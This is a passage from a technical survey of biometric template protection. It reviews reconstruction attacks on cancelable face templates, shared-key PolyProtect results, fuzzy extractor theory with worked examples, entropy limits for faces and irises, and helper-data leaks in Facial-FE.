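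Guo and Du then gave the attacker only 30 photographs with their altered versions, which were used to check the attack rather than train it. The network still matched altered images to people in 92% to 96% of cases. Face++ accepted at least one of five regenerated faces for about 95% of people, but Amazon's service did so for only 45% to 57%. Guo and Du suggest that Amazon's service is stricter or more sensitive to generated images. Because results differ between commercial services, testing against only one is not enough to measure the risk of impersonation.

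Han and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They attacked the embeddings that four privacy-preserving systems compute, including one they had designed. Average success rates ranged from 67.6% to 84.4%, compared with 77.2% and 83.7% for two ordinary face recognition networks.

Designers of these systems had mostly measured how closely a reconstruction resembled the original photograph pixel by pixel, which is a poor guide to identity. Guo and Du found that two photographs of one person had a structural similarity of 0.235, on a scale where identical images score 1, and a face similarity of 0.586. A photograph and a version altered to change the identity had a structural similarity of 0.841 and a face similarity of 0.008. An attacker who regenerates the right face in a new pose would therefore score badly on the pixel test and still identify the person.

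FracFace's designers defended their system in the public review of their paper by citing a study in which over 76% of participants relied on guesswork when trying to infer identity from protected images, and fewer than 13% used age, gender or ethnicity. That study tested human viewers, not software. Guo and Du trained simple networks on the embeddings extracted from FracFace images. The networks predicted gender correctly 82% of the time, race 50% of the time among seven categories, and age to within 7.5 years on average.

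Guo and Du propose two defenses. The first adds a secret key to the conversion, so that an attacker without the key cannot produce examples to learn from. The second compares faces under formal encryption, which they consider practical because one published system takes only 2.83 milliseconds per pair of faces. Both depend on keeping a key secret, and neither stops an attacker who can query the live system repeatedly, so operators also need to limit failed attempts. The attack in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* uses only accept or reject decisions and produces face images that pass more than 98% of the time.

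### Schemes that rely on an argument

Some designers call a scheme irreversible mainly because of a mathematical argument. Felouat, Wang and Echizen (2025), in *GFT-GCN*, protect templates computed from three-dimensional face scans. Their transform adds random noise and a change that depends on the user's key in each of 25 to 75 steps. They describe the result as irreversible mainly because the protected template has much higher entropy than the original (its values are less predictable), the two share little information, and an attacker would have to undo every step under uncertainty. They call this last problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

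High entropy does not show that the original is hidden. Adding twenty random digits to the end of a phone number makes the string far less predictable, but anyone can still read the number. The NP-hardness argument concerns exact solutions in the worst case, whereas an attacker needs only an approximate solution in a typical case. The protected templates must also retain information about identity, since the system still recognises people from them with an equal error rate as low as 1.4%.

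Felouat and colleagues tested one attack, which repeatedly adjusts a guess to make its protected version resemble the target. It succeeded in 73% to 97% of cases at the loosest of three thresholds, 11% to 45% at the middle one, and 0% to 12% at the one that worked best for recognition. The last range is the most relevant for impersonation, because an operator would use that threshold. The researchers did not try a network trained to invert the transform, the kind of attack that succeeded against MLP-Hash.

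*ChaRVoC* similarly argues that a voice template is "unrecoverable" because several recordings can produce the same bits, so nobody can be sure which one did. This rules out recovering the exact recording, but an impostor needs only one that matches. The argument for PolyProtect is similar, since it relies on having too few equations to determine a unique solution, yet the better solver inverted most templates made with random keys with no additional equations.

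### One key for everyone

Per-person keys prevent deduplication, because someone who enrols twice gets two keys and two records that do not match. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel measured this in *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (October 2026). When every scan had its own random key, the system missed about 90% of pairs from the same person at every false match rate from 0.01% to 1%.

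The operator could instead transform each newcomer's scan with every stored key and compare each result with the record made with that key. Stragapede and colleagues did this with their Ethiopian faces. The right person ranked first in 93.7% to 97.4% of searches, depending on the overlap, compared with 98.1% without protection. But each search requires one transform per enrolled person, and whoever runs it needs everyone's key.

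Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues tested a single key for the whole system, which lets the operator compare records directly. With a random shared key, their solver inverted 91.3% to 100% of templates at a false match rate of 0.1%. They then tried three ways of choosing the shared key.

| How the shared key was chosen | Templates inverted |
|---|---|
| At random | 91.3% to 100% |
| From keys that had worked for individual people | 0.5% to 3.4% |
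| By testing keys on random numbers instead of faces | 0.1% to 1.1% |
| By assembling parts of keys that had passed that test | 2.1% to 10.1% |

Testing on random numbers worked best and needs no biometric data, so an operator can find a key before enrolling anyone. A 48-hour search found 104 keys that passed the strictest test. The good keys had a small coefficient on the term with exponent 1 and a large one on the term with exponent 2. This makes sense because a term with exponent 1 only scales an embedding value, while squaring hides its sign by giving the same result for 0.2 and −0.2. Recognition was slightly less accurate than with chosen per-person keys, and the researchers name accuracy as the next thing to improve.

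A shared key is harder to replace after a leak. An operator that has kept only protected templates cannot transform them again with a new key, so it must scan everyone again. Anyone who obtains the key can also transform a photograph of a known person and look for the matching record, without inverting any template.

The researchers tested shared keys only against the solver, but a shared key would also help an attacker who uses machine learning. Whoever has it can protect any number of public photographs and train a network on the results. In the closest published test, Han and colleagues tested MLP-Hash with one key for everyone, and the reconstructions passed 54.7% to 82.1% of the time. PolyProtect is a different transform and might do better, but it needs the same test before an aid agency relies on a shared key to protect the people in its database.

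## Fuzzy extractors, which derive a stable key from a noisy scan

Cancelable biometrics depend on a key that a thief may steal along with the template. A fuzzy extractor needs no stored secret because it computes a secret string from the scan itself. The operator keeps only public data that lets a later scan reproduce the same string. The idea comes from password storage, where a website keeps a hash of each password, so a thief who copies the database still has to guess the passwords.

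### Why a website can hash a password but not a scan

A website runs a password through a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and stores the result. At each login it applies the function again and compares the two results. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008), the full version of a 2004 conference paper, gives two reasons why this method fails for biometrics.

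The first problem is noise, since even one differing bit changes the hash completely. A system could hash every string close to the new scan until one matches the stored hash. For a 12-bit string with at most one wrong bit, that takes up to 13 attempts. For a 2,048-bit iris code with 30% of the bits wrong, it takes up to about 2^1,800.

The second is that scans are not uniformly random. The security of a one-way function assumes that every input is equally likely, but some scans are likelier than others, and an attacker tries those first. Cryptographers therefore measure a secret by its min-entropy, which depends only on the likeliest value:

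min-entropy = −log₂(probability of the likeliest value)

If the likeliest value has a probability of 1/64, the min-entropy is 6 bits, however many rarer values there are.

### The definition

A fuzzy extractor consists of two procedures. Gen ("generate") takes the template w from the enrolment scan and produces a key R and helper data P. Rep ("reproduce") takes the template w′ from a later scan, together with P, and produces a key again. Dodis and colleagues set two conditions:

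- **Correctness:** if w and w′ differ in at most t places, Rep(w′, P) = R.
- **Security:** if w comes from any source with at least m bits of min-entropy, then R is within ε of uniformly random, even for someone who has seen P.

"Within ε" means no test can tell R from a string of coin flips with an advantage of more than ε, however much computing power the tester has. Dodis and colleagues suggest an ε of 2^−80 is small enough in practice.

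The security condition covers any source with enough min-entropy, so designers do not need to know how irises or faces vary across a population. The survey *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Reyzin and Smith, 2007) argues that relying on measurements of that variation is dangerous because an attacker may have better measurements.

A login server stores P and the output of a one-way function applied to R. When someone logs in, it runs Rep on the new scan, applies the same function to the result and compares the output with the stored value. An operator can also encrypt a person's record with R and then delete R, so that only a new scan of that person opens the record.

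If the new scan differs from the old one in more than t places, the definition allows Rep to output anything, including the right key. How often the system accepts strangers therefore still depends on how far apart different people's templates are.

### Two parts, a secure sketch and a randomness extractor

The usual design handles noise and uneven probabilities separately. A secure sketch handles the noise. At enrolment it computes a public string s from w, and later it recovers w exactly from s and any w′ within t errors. Knowing s must not make w much easier to guess.

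The public string s may reveal little about most templates and a lot about a few. Dodis and colleagues therefore take the attacker's average chance of guessing w after seeing s, and convert that chance into bits. Suppose s reveals a 1,000-bit secret completely half of the time and nothing otherwise. An attacker would guess the secret about half of the time, so it has only about one bit of security, even though averaging the bits left in the two cases would give 500.

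A randomness extractor deals with the uneven probabilities by condensing a long string that is hard to guess into a shorter one that looks uniformly random. It uses a random seed that can be public. Gen runs both parts on w and stores s and the seed as the helper data. Rep recovers w from the new scan and applies the extractor with the same seed, which gives the same key.

### The code-offset construction, worked through

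The standard sketch for bit strings uses an error-correcting code, a set of strings that differ from each other in enough positions that a receiver can repair a damaged one. The simplest such code is the 3-fold repetition code, which writes each bit three times. The message 1011 becomes the codeword 111 000 111 111, and a majority vote in each block of three corrects one wrong bit per block.

A template is not normally a codeword, so the sketch stores the difference between the template and a randomly chosen codeword.

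| Step | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment reading w | 101 | 100 | 011 | 110 |
| Random codeword c | 111 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| Helper data s = w ⊕ c | 010 | 100 | 100 | 001 |
| New reading w′ | 100 | 100 | 011 | 110 |
| w′ ⊕ s | 110 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| After majority vote | 111 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| Message | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the new reading, the third bit is flipped. XORing the reading with the helper data gives the codeword with the same bit flipped, and the majority vote corrects it. The system then computes c ⊕ s to recover the original reading, 101 100 011 110. If two bits in a block were flipped, the vote would give the wrong bit. For example, if the first block had read 000, the XOR would have given 010, and the vote would have given 0 instead of 1.

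Juels and Wattenberg proposed using the message itself, here 1011, as the key. Dodis and colleagues point out that this is safe only if every reading is equally likely. Suppose everyone's reading starts with 0. The helper data for the first block, 010, means that the reading's first block is 010 or 101, and only 010 starts with 0. The codeword block must then be 000, which gives an attacker the first bit of the key without any scan.

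The general design therefore applies an extractor to the recovered reading. One simple extractor uses the seed to pick positions at random, then outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits there are 1 and 0 otherwise. The reading above has three 1s among positions 1, 2, 6, 8 and 10, which gives a 1. It has four among positions 2, 3, 4, 9 and 11, which gives a 0, so the two-bit key is 10.

### How much the helper data gives away

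Each block of the codeword is 000 or 111, so each block of helper data equals either the matching block of the reading or that block with every bit flipped. This leaves an attacker with two possibilities per block instead of eight, so the helper data leaks 2 bits per block and 8 in total. In general, with a code that turns k message bits into n bits, the helper data can leak up to n − k bits, here 12 − 4 = 8.

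If all 4,096 readings are equally likely, the reading has 12 bits of min-entropy, and 12 − 8 = 4 remain. If the reading has only 6 bits, the bound gives 6 − 8 = −2, which guarantees nothing, and the helper data can reveal the whole reading. For example, suppose the first bit of every block is always 0, the last block is always 000, and the other six bits vary freely. This gives 64 equally likely readings, or 6 bits of min-entropy. The helper data leaves two possibilities for each block, and only one starts with 0, so the attacker learns the whole reading.

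A source can be secure even when the bound guarantees nothing. If every block of every reading were 000 or 111, the min-entropy would be only 4 bits, but the helper data would be a random codeword and would reveal nothing. The bound describes the worst case, which matters for designers who do not know how templates are distributed.

For binary templates, Dodis and colleagues show that a secure sketch leaves at least m − (n − k) bits, and that the extractor can then produce a key of length

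ℓ = m − (n − k) − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2

In the example with 12 bits of min-entropy, an ε of 1/4 gives a 2-bit key. With an ε of 2^−80, extracting the key loses 158 bits on top of the loss to the sketch, so a 128-bit key would need 286 bits of min-entropy left after the sketch.

Designers can avoid much of this loss by using a cryptographic hash as the extractor and treating it as a perfectly random function. This simplification is common, but a proof that relies on it doesn't apply to any real hash. According to the 2007 survey, an attacker then needs about 2^(m̃ − log₂(1/ε)) hash computations to gain an advantage of ε, where m̃ is the min-entropy left after the sketch. With 128 bits left and an ε of 2^−40, that is about 2^88 computations.

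A better code also reduces the loss. A shortened Hamming code with 8 message bits in 12 corrects any single error and loses only 4 bits, but unlike the repetition code, it cannot correct one error in each block.

However, no code can avoid the loss entirely. *Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-Entropy Distributions* (Canetti, Fuller and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit for any fuzzy extractor that must work for every source of a given min-entropy. Any 12-bit string has 13 strings within one error of it, counting itself. If a source contained only those 13, an attacker could run Rep on the middle one and always get the key. The min-entropy must therefore exceed log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits.

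For a 2,048-bit iris code with 30% errors, the same limit is about 1,800 bits, but Canetti and colleagues cite an estimate of 249 bits for the entropy of such a code. A fuzzy extractor for iris codes at that error rate therefore has to use some property of irises besides their total entropy.

### A secret key does not mean a secret scan

The security condition concerns only R and does not require that the scan stay hidden. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) gives an example in which the condition holds but the key reveals the scan to within 1. The possible scans are the numbers 0, 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 12 and 13, all equally likely, and two scans belong together if they differ by at most 1. Gen divides the scan by 4, rounds down and writes the result in binary as the key. The helper data is always 00.

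| Scan | Key |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 00 |
| 4 or 5 | 01 |
| 8 or 9 | 10 |
| 12 or 13 | 11 |

This scheme meets the definition perfectly. Any two scans that belong together give the same key, all four keys are equally likely, and the helper data is constant, so ε is 0. Yet anyone who learns that the key is 10 knows that the scan was 8 or 9. Using longer numbers does not help, because the key always reveals all but the last bit of the scan.

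This matters if a thief can obtain the key, for example because the server stores it to compare with later ones. Prabhakar and colleagues add a further step, in which the key must be a one-way hash of some intermediate value. They prove that an attacker who has the stored key and helper data then finds a scan close to the original with a probability of at most

ε_FE + ε_OW + α

The first term is the extractor's ε, the second is the chance of reversing the hash, and the third is the chance that the attacker finds a close scan that fails to reproduce the key. The bound is useful only if all three are tiny, and the first is tiny only if the source has enough min-entropy. That requirement is demanding for real face embeddings. Prabhakar and colleagues reconstructed faces from the helper data of existing schemes that used a one-way hash.

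Helper data may also reveal particular facts about a scan, even if the whole scan remains hard to guess. In the worked example, anyone with the helper data can tell whether the first two bits of the reading are equal. Dodis, Reyzin and Smith note that hiding every property, such as sex, ethnic origin or disease, requires a stronger definition of security.

A fuzzy extractor also doesn't protect against someone who already has a good scan of the person, since anyone can run Rep. *Biometrics-Based Authenticated Key Exchange with Multi-Factor Fuzzy Extractor* (2024) raises this objection to designs that derive the key from biometric data alone. The risk is greatest for faces, because public photographs may be close enough. To address this, the paper builds a password or other secret into the extractor. Like per-person keys, this would prevent deduplication.

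### Enrolling the same person more than once

The original definition covers a single use of Gen, but one person may enrol with both a bank and a clinic. *Reusable Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Boyen, 2004) showed that several definitions and constructions of the time were inadequate for repeated use, and proposed two stricter models. In the first, the attacker sees the helper data from several enrolments. In the second, an insider attacker also has access to keys.

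The repetition code shows what a second enrolment can reveal. Suppose the bank holds the helper data above, 010 100 100 001. The clinic enrols the later reading, 100 100 011 110, with the codeword 000 111 111 000, and stores 100 011 100 110. Someone who obtains both records can combine them:

010 100 100 001 ⊕ 100 011 100 110 = 110 111 000 111

The result is one bit away from the codeword 111 111 000 111. In this code, combining two codewords always gives another codeword, so the leftover bit is the difference between the two readings. The attacker learns nothing about the readings except that they differ in the third bit.

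This reasoning holds if the noise is independent of the person's template, as the proofs for most reusable designs assume. Canetti and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds for biometrics. Eyelashes, for example, cause errors specific to the person.

Reuse can be much more harmful if the two records use different codes. Each code gives the attacker a different set of equations about the same template, as several PolyProtect records do. Prabhakar and colleagues tested a scheme that draws a new random code at each enrolment. From two enrolments of the same photograph, they recovered the exact input in all 1,000 cases.

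The combined records also show that the bank's customer is probably the clinic's patient. If the two readings were unrelated, the result would lie within one bit of a codeword only about 5% of the time, and longer codes usually make such coincidences much rarer. Canetti and colleagues treat unlinkability as a separate property from reusability and do not cover it. A fuzzy extractor can therefore keep its keys secret across many enrolments and still fail the unlinkability requirement in ISO/IEC 24745.

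### Sample-then-lock

Canetti and colleagues define reusability more strictly than Boyen in one respect, because they allow the readings to be related in any way. The attacker sees the helper data from every enrolment and every key except one, and that key must still look random.

Sample-then-lock has no secure sketch, so it never recovers the original reading. Gen chooses a random key, picks a few random positions in the template, and locks a copy of the key with the bits found there. It then locks more copies of the same key, using different positions each time. The locks use a cryptographic hash, and trying the wrong bits reveals only that they are wrong. Rep reads the same positions in the new scan and tries each lock until one opens.

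In the worked example, a lock on positions 1, 4 and 9 needs the bits 1, 1 and 1. The new reading has the same bits there, so the lock opens. A lock on positions 3, 5 and 8 stays shut because the third bit has flipped.

One lock in which every bit agrees is enough to recover the key, but such locks become rare as the noise increases. The table applies the researchers' formula to locks that each use 64 positions, ignoring a small correction for the length of the template.

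| Share of bits that differ | Chance that one lock opens | Locks needed for a 95% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 850 | 2,500 |
| 20% | 1 in 1.6 million | 4.8 million |
| 30% | 1 in 8 billion | 25 billion |

Using fewer positions makes the locks open more often but also makes the bits that open them easier to guess. An attacker needs at most 2^64 guesses for a lock on 64 positions, and far fewer if neighbouring bits tend to agree. Sample-then-lock can therefore work for templates whose total entropy is too low for a general-purpose extractor, but only if error rates are modest and random samples of the template are hard to guess.

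A template can be hard to guess as a whole and still fail this condition. If it consists of a few random bits, each repeated many times, a sample will often contain the same bit more than once. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify either the condition or the min-entropy for a physical source such as the iris.

### Recent designs for noisy sources and for tampering

Sample-then-lock relies on the hash behaving like a random function. *Robust and Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-entropy Rate Randomness Sources* (Panja, Jiang and Safavi-Naini, 2024) replaces the hash with a randomness extractor, which remains secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

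In return they need a stronger assumption, that a random sample of the template stays hard to guess even for someone who knows many of the other bits. The locks from all enrolments must also use fewer positions in total than the number of bits assumed known. A 2,048-bit template therefore allows only about 30 samples of 64 bits in a person's lifetime, but a single enrolment with 10% errors needs 2,500 (see the table above). The design shows that reuse is possible without computational assumptions, but it does not suit iris codes of that length and error rate.

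Their second design also detects changes to the helper data, a property called robustness. Without it, an attacker who can alter a stored record might make Rep produce a different key without anyone noticing. Panja and colleagues cite a result that an extractor that works for every source of a given min-entropy can be robust only if that min-entropy is at least half the template's length, or 1,024 bits for a 2,048-bit template.

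Designs intended to be reusable, robust and resistant to quantum computers have a poor record so far. In *Revisiting Post-quantum Robustly Reusable Fuzzy Extractors*, Panja and Safavi-Naini broke two of them, despite published proofs that this was impossible. An attacker could alter the helper data from one enrolment so that Rep accepted it and produced the wrong key. Of the designs they did not break, some need far more entropy than any common biometric supplies, and others rely on idealised hash functions or a weaker definition of security.

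Their own replacement needs about 8 bits of min-entropy for each bit of security, plus whatever the secure sketch loses. At the usual 128-bit security level, that is 1,024 bits before allowing for noise, about four times the estimate for an iris code.

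## How much secrecy faces and irises supply, and tests of fuzzy extractors

A fuzzy extractor stores no secret, so its protection depends on how hard the scan is to guess. A password must be guessed exactly, but a guessed scan only has to fall within the permitted number of errors, so tolerating more noise makes guessing easier.

### A guess only has to be close

Fuller, Reyzin and Smith, in *When are Fuzzy Extractors Possible?*, measure this difficulty with fuzzy min-entropy. Suppose an attacker knows how templates are distributed in the population and picks the one template w′ that lies within t errors of as many people as possible. The fuzzy min-entropy is

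H = −log₂( max over w′ of Pr[W is within t errors of w′] )

where W is the template of a randomly chosen person. If the best guess matches one person in 1,024, H is 10 bits. Fuller and colleagues prove that a fuzzy extractor's key cannot be longer than H, because anyone can run Rep on the best guess.

Nobody can calculate the best guess for real faces or irises, but the false match rate (FMR) sets a limit. The FMR is the average success rate of guesses drawn at random from the population. The best guess does at least as well as the average one, so

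H ≤ log₂(1/FMR)

| FMR | Highest possible fuzzy min-entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 bits |
| 1 in a billion | 29.9 bits |
| 1 in 10^20 (Daugman's figure for two irises) | 66.4 bits |

At a false match rate of one in a million, a thief who has copied a record can expect to find a matching face after about a million tries. Locking the account after a few failed logins doesn't prevent this, because the thief can test guesses against the stolen copy. The face scheme that Prabhakar and colleagues propose checks a scan in about 0.9 milliseconds, so a million guesses take about 15 minutes.

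Better cryptography cannot remove this limit. If a system can decide from a scan and its stored data alone whether the scan belongs to the enrolled person, a thief with the same data can run the same check on guessed scans. The limit therefore applies to hashed templates, to fuzzy extractors and to cancelable biometrics whose keys have leaked. A deliberately slow hash helps a little, since making each guess a thousand times slower adds about 10 bits of work.

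A larger improvement requires a secret that the thief does not have. *May the Force Not Be with you* (Boldyreva, Mohan and Tang, 2025) uses an oblivious pseudorandom function, in which a server with a secret key helps to process a guess without seeing it. The attacker then needs the server's help for every guess, but only while the server's key stays secret.

The FMR limit is also a quick check on published claims. *Cryptographic Authentication from the Iris* (Simhadri, Steel and Fuller, 2019) reviewed a scheme by Hao and colleagues that claimed a 140-bit key from the iris. Its designers had also calculated that a random iris would succeed with a probability of 2^−44, which caps the security at 44 bits. Other iris schemes claimed keys of more than 40 bits but reported false matches in tests. A true 40-bit key should produce its first false match only when a collection approaches a million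 people, and no published iris collection was near that size.

### Templates are not evenly spread

The fuzzy min-entropy can be well below the FMR limit if some people's templates lie close together. For example, in a group of 100 people, ten might look so alike that the software matches any two of them, while the other 90 match nobody else. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 45 match, so the FMR is 1 in 110 and the limit is 6.8 bits. But an attacker who presents a face from the group of ten matches 10 people in 100, so the fuzzy min-entropy is only 3.3 bits.

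Real face templates are uneven in this way. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, tested small sets of "master faces", artificial faces chosen to match as many people as possible. Earlier studies had found that such faces did no better than strangers' photographs against modern software. In the new tests, at false match rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, the master faces succeeded 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as strangers' photographs within 5 to 30 attempts. The systems tested included Amazon's commercial service, where master faces succeeded at most 6.6 times as often.

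The highest figure is also one of the least certain, because it comes from matches with 0.076% of the photographs in LFW, which is ten at most. The results at an FMR of one in 10,000 are based on more matches. At that setting, five chosen faces matched 0.44% of LFW on ElasticFace, against about 0.05% for five strangers. The best of the five must therefore match at least 0.088% of the photographs, so the fuzzy min-entropy is about 10.1 bits or less, three bits below the FMR limit of 13.3. Paik and colleagues sent images directly to the software without testing cameras, but the number of bits concerns an attacker with a stolen record, who does not need a camera.

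### Why the standard guarantee is empty for irises

Iris codes have much lower false match rates than faces, and 2,048 bits would be plenty if they were independent. They are not, because neighbouring bits tend to agree. Daugman estimated how many independent bits an iris code is worth by comparing codes from different eyes. If the bits were tosses of a coin, the share that differ would vary around an average p with standard deviation σ, and the number of tosses would be

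N = p(1 − p) / σ²

With 2,048 independent bits and p = 0.5, σ would be 0.011. Daugman's comparisons had a σ of 0.032, as expected if each code held only 249 independent bits. Statisticians call 249 the number of degrees of freedom.

The result depends on the software. Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Seeded Ising Model and Statistical Natures of Human Iris Templates*, applied Daugman's method to codes of the same length from a different program and got 352 degrees of freedom. They also rebuilt whole codes from a random selection of their bits. With 342 bits, the rebuilt code matched the original about as well as another scan of the same eye would.

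Neither method measures min-entropy, which depends on the most likely iris rather than on the typical spread. Simhadri and colleagues note that 33 bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a unique number. They interpret 249 bits as the randomness involved in forming a new iris, which is the right figure for an attacker who has to invent irises. A thief with a copy of a national iris register can instead try every eye in it, which takes about 2^31 guesses for a register of 1.4 billion people.

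The usual fuzzy extractor stores the difference between the template and a codeword, and this helper data can leak as many bits as the error-correcting code adds in redundancy. To correct a share p of errors in n bits, even the best code needs about n × h₂(p) bits of redundancy, where

h₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For 20% errors, h₂ is 0.722, so a 2,048-bit code needs about 1,479 bits. Subtracting them from 249 leaves −1,230.

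| Share of bits that differ | Redundancy needed | What remains of 249 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 961 | −712 |
| 20% | 1,479 | −1,230 |
| 30% | 1,805 | −1,556 |

Simhadri and colleagues report error rates of about 10% under controlled conditions and 30% for more realistic photographs. The result would be positive only if two scans of an eye differed in fewer than about 34 of the 2,048 bits (under 2%).

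Modern software reduces the deficit but does not remove it. In *FiveEyes*, Demarest, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) consider a 1,024-bit code from a neural network, with 19% of the bits differing between scans. The code needs 718 bits of redundancy. If all its bits were independent, 306 would remain, but statistical tests put its entropy below 250 bits, so subtracting the redundancy again gives a negative result. They found the same for every iris program they analysed. In *Iris Biometric Security Challenges and Possible Solutions*, Itkis, Chandar and colleagues (2015) had warned that fuzzy extractors guarantee nothing for many biometrics that identify people very well.

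A negative result does not give an attacker a way to recover the iris, because the calculation subtracts the largest possible leak, while the actual leak depends on how the codes of real irises are distributed. Fuller and colleagues note that the two most similar codes on record from different irises differed in 548 bits. If a system tolerates 205 errors, or 10%, one guess can match two people only if their codes differ in at most 410 bits. No pair on record is that close, so the fuzzy min-entropy may be much higher than the formula suggests. A system that tolerates 30% accepts up to 614 errors, more than the 548 bits between the two most similar codes. Good photographs let a system tolerate fewer errors, so they improve security as well as convenience.

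Fuller and colleagues also show that if designers knew the exact distribution of irises, they could extract a key almost as long as the fuzzy min-entropy, although perhaps not in a practical amount of time. They show that without that knowledge, no single extractor can protect every source with high fuzzy min-entropy against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Nobody knows the distribution exactly, so a proof for a usable iris scheme has to assume more about irises than high fuzzy min-entropy.

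### Iris keys of 32 to 105 bits

Sample-then-lock relies on random selections of a template's bits being hard to guess. Using the Notre Dame iris collection of 356 people, also used in the RESIST attack, Simhadri and colleagues estimated that it provides 32 bits of security, even when one person enrols repeatedly. They considered this too weak to use alone and suggested adding a password, which recent estimates put at about 22 bits.

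The figure of 32 bits was too high. *A Secure and Practical Sample-then-lock Scheme for Iris Recognition* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that exploit selections with unusually low entropy. Every lock contains the same key, so an attacker needs to open only the weakest one. Simhadri and colleagues had averaged over ten selections. They relied on a proof by Canetti and colleagues, in which Demarest and colleagues later found an error. The corrected measure is the entropy of the weakest selection. In one set of locks, the average entropy was 66 bits and the minimum was 52.

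Demarest and colleagues trained a neural network to produce iris codes suited to deriving keys, and favoured the bits that change least between scans. In *Fuzzy Extractors are Practical*, Shukla, Demarest and colleagues (2025) improved both the network and the choice of bits.

| Scheme | Estimated security | Genuine scans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simhadri and colleagues | 32 bits (since found too high) | 60% |
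| Demarest and colleagues, higher security | 65 bits | 12% |
| Demarest and colleagues, medium security | 50 bits | 45% |
| Shukla and colleagues | 105 bits | 92% |

A system that accepts 12% of genuine scans is hardly usable. Demarest and colleagues raised acceptance by taking several scans at login and using the most common value of each bit, which does not weaken the stored record. In two of their settings, acceptance rose from 51% to 81% and from 14% to 41%.

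The 2025 result is the first in this series to combine a long key with a tolerable rejection rate. Part of the gain comes from a tighter calculation rather than a design that is harder to attack. The calculation nearly doubles the estimated security under assumptions that Shukla and colleagues call reasonable. They state that their only statistical assumption is that the min-entropy estimates are accurate.

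That assumption extends far beyond the data. The Notre Dame collection covers 712 eyes, which form about 253,000 pairs, so comparing them can reveal a false match rate only down to roughly one in 250,000, or 18 bits. A security level of 105 bits requires a rate no higher than one in 4 × 10^31. The estimate reaches that level by fitting the coin-toss model to the distances between different eyes and extrapolating. The model fits typical distances well, but guessing attacks exploit unusual cases, such as two selections that agree far more often than the model predicts. According to Demarest and colleagues, a provably accurate estimate would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the entropy.

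### Face schemes that leaked through their helper data

Face embeddings need a different construction because they consist of real numbers. Facial-FE, which Zhang, Cui and Yu proposed in 2021, replaces the list of codewords with a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. For example, in one dimension with a grid of multiples of ten, an embedding value of 37 rounds to 40, and the system stores the difference, 3. If a later scan gives 39, the system adds 3 to get 42, rounds to 40 and subtracts 3, which recovers 37. The system stores a hash of 37 rather than 37 itself.

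The stored 3 reveals that the value's last digit is 7. Prabhakar and colleagues found that this remainder reveals a lot about whose face it was, although designers had hoped it would reveal little, because people's embeddings do not fit neatly into the cells of the grid. Choosing a random grid point does not help. If the system picked 210 instead of 40, it would store 173, which still reveals a last digit of 7.

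They estimated the damage with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs of about 10,000 people. They enrolled a face, then measured how uncertain its key remained for an attacker who could test every photograph in the collection against the helper data. For a version of Facial-FE that uses the eight-dimensional E8 lattice, the estimated uncertainty fell from 3.62 bits to 0.024 when the attacker also discarded people whose photographs gave inconsistent keys. At 3.62 bits, the most likely key is right about 8% of the time, and at 0.024 bits it is right about 98% of the time. For the 24-dimensional Leech lattice, the estimate fell from 4.98 bits to 0.06.

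Prabhakar and colleagues caution that the starting values reflect the sample size and do not estimate the entropy of human faces. The estimates also average only ten enrolments. Because the attacker's collection included the enrolled person, the drop best shows what helper data reveals to someone who already has a list of suspects and several photographs of each.

Reconstruction does not need such a list. Prabhakar and colleagues trained PIPE, an attack based on a diffusion model, on helper data from other people's faces and tested it on 1,000 people from each of three collections. They counted a reconstruction as successful when its ordinary embedding was close enough to that of the original photograph. The next table gives the results on CelebA, where strangers' photographs pass that test in about 0.9% of cases. The last column gives results for an earlier attack from Idiap.

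| Protection | Genuine pairs accepted | FMR | PIPE | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 0.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Facial-FE, E8 lattice | 92.9% | 11.2% | 99.8% | 81.8% |
| Facial-FE, Leech lattice | 92.3% | 3.3% | 65.1% | 19.3% |
| Facial-FE, Leech lattice, random grid point | 92.3% | 3.3% | 66.5% | 0.8% |
| Snapper-FE | 83.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Across the three collections, PIPE recovered 61.4% to 99.8% of the faces behind Facial-FE records. The earlier attack succeeded only 0.8% of the time on the version with a random grid point, but four times in five on the E8 version. Older attacks did little or no better than chance on the random version, so anyone who had judged it by those attacks would have called it safe.

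The success rates come from the easiest test, matching against the photograph used to create the record, and from a loose threshold. Prabhakar and colleagues also tuned Facial-FE to accept most genuine users, whereas its designers claimed security at a setting that rejects 70% of them. The attack therefore does not directly refute the 45 bits of security that Shukla and colleagues attribute to Zhang's team. But that figure assumes that face templates are independent of the error-correcting code, and the leak through the remainder is evidence against that assumption.

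### A replacement that stores only hashes

Snapper-FE, the replacement that Prabhakar and colleagues propose, rounds the embedding to the nearest grid point and stores only a hash of that point instead of a difference. On the grid of tens, 37 rounds to 40, so the system stores a hash of 40. A later scan of 39 also rounds to 40 and matches, but a scan of 34 rounds to 30 and fails, although it is only 3 away from 37.

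To make up for such failures, Snapper-FE divides the embedding into 21 blocks of 24 numbers, hashes each block separately and accepts a scan if at least four hashes match. A genuine scan usually reproduces only some of the hashes, so the scheme can check an identity but cannot supply a key for encrypting a record.

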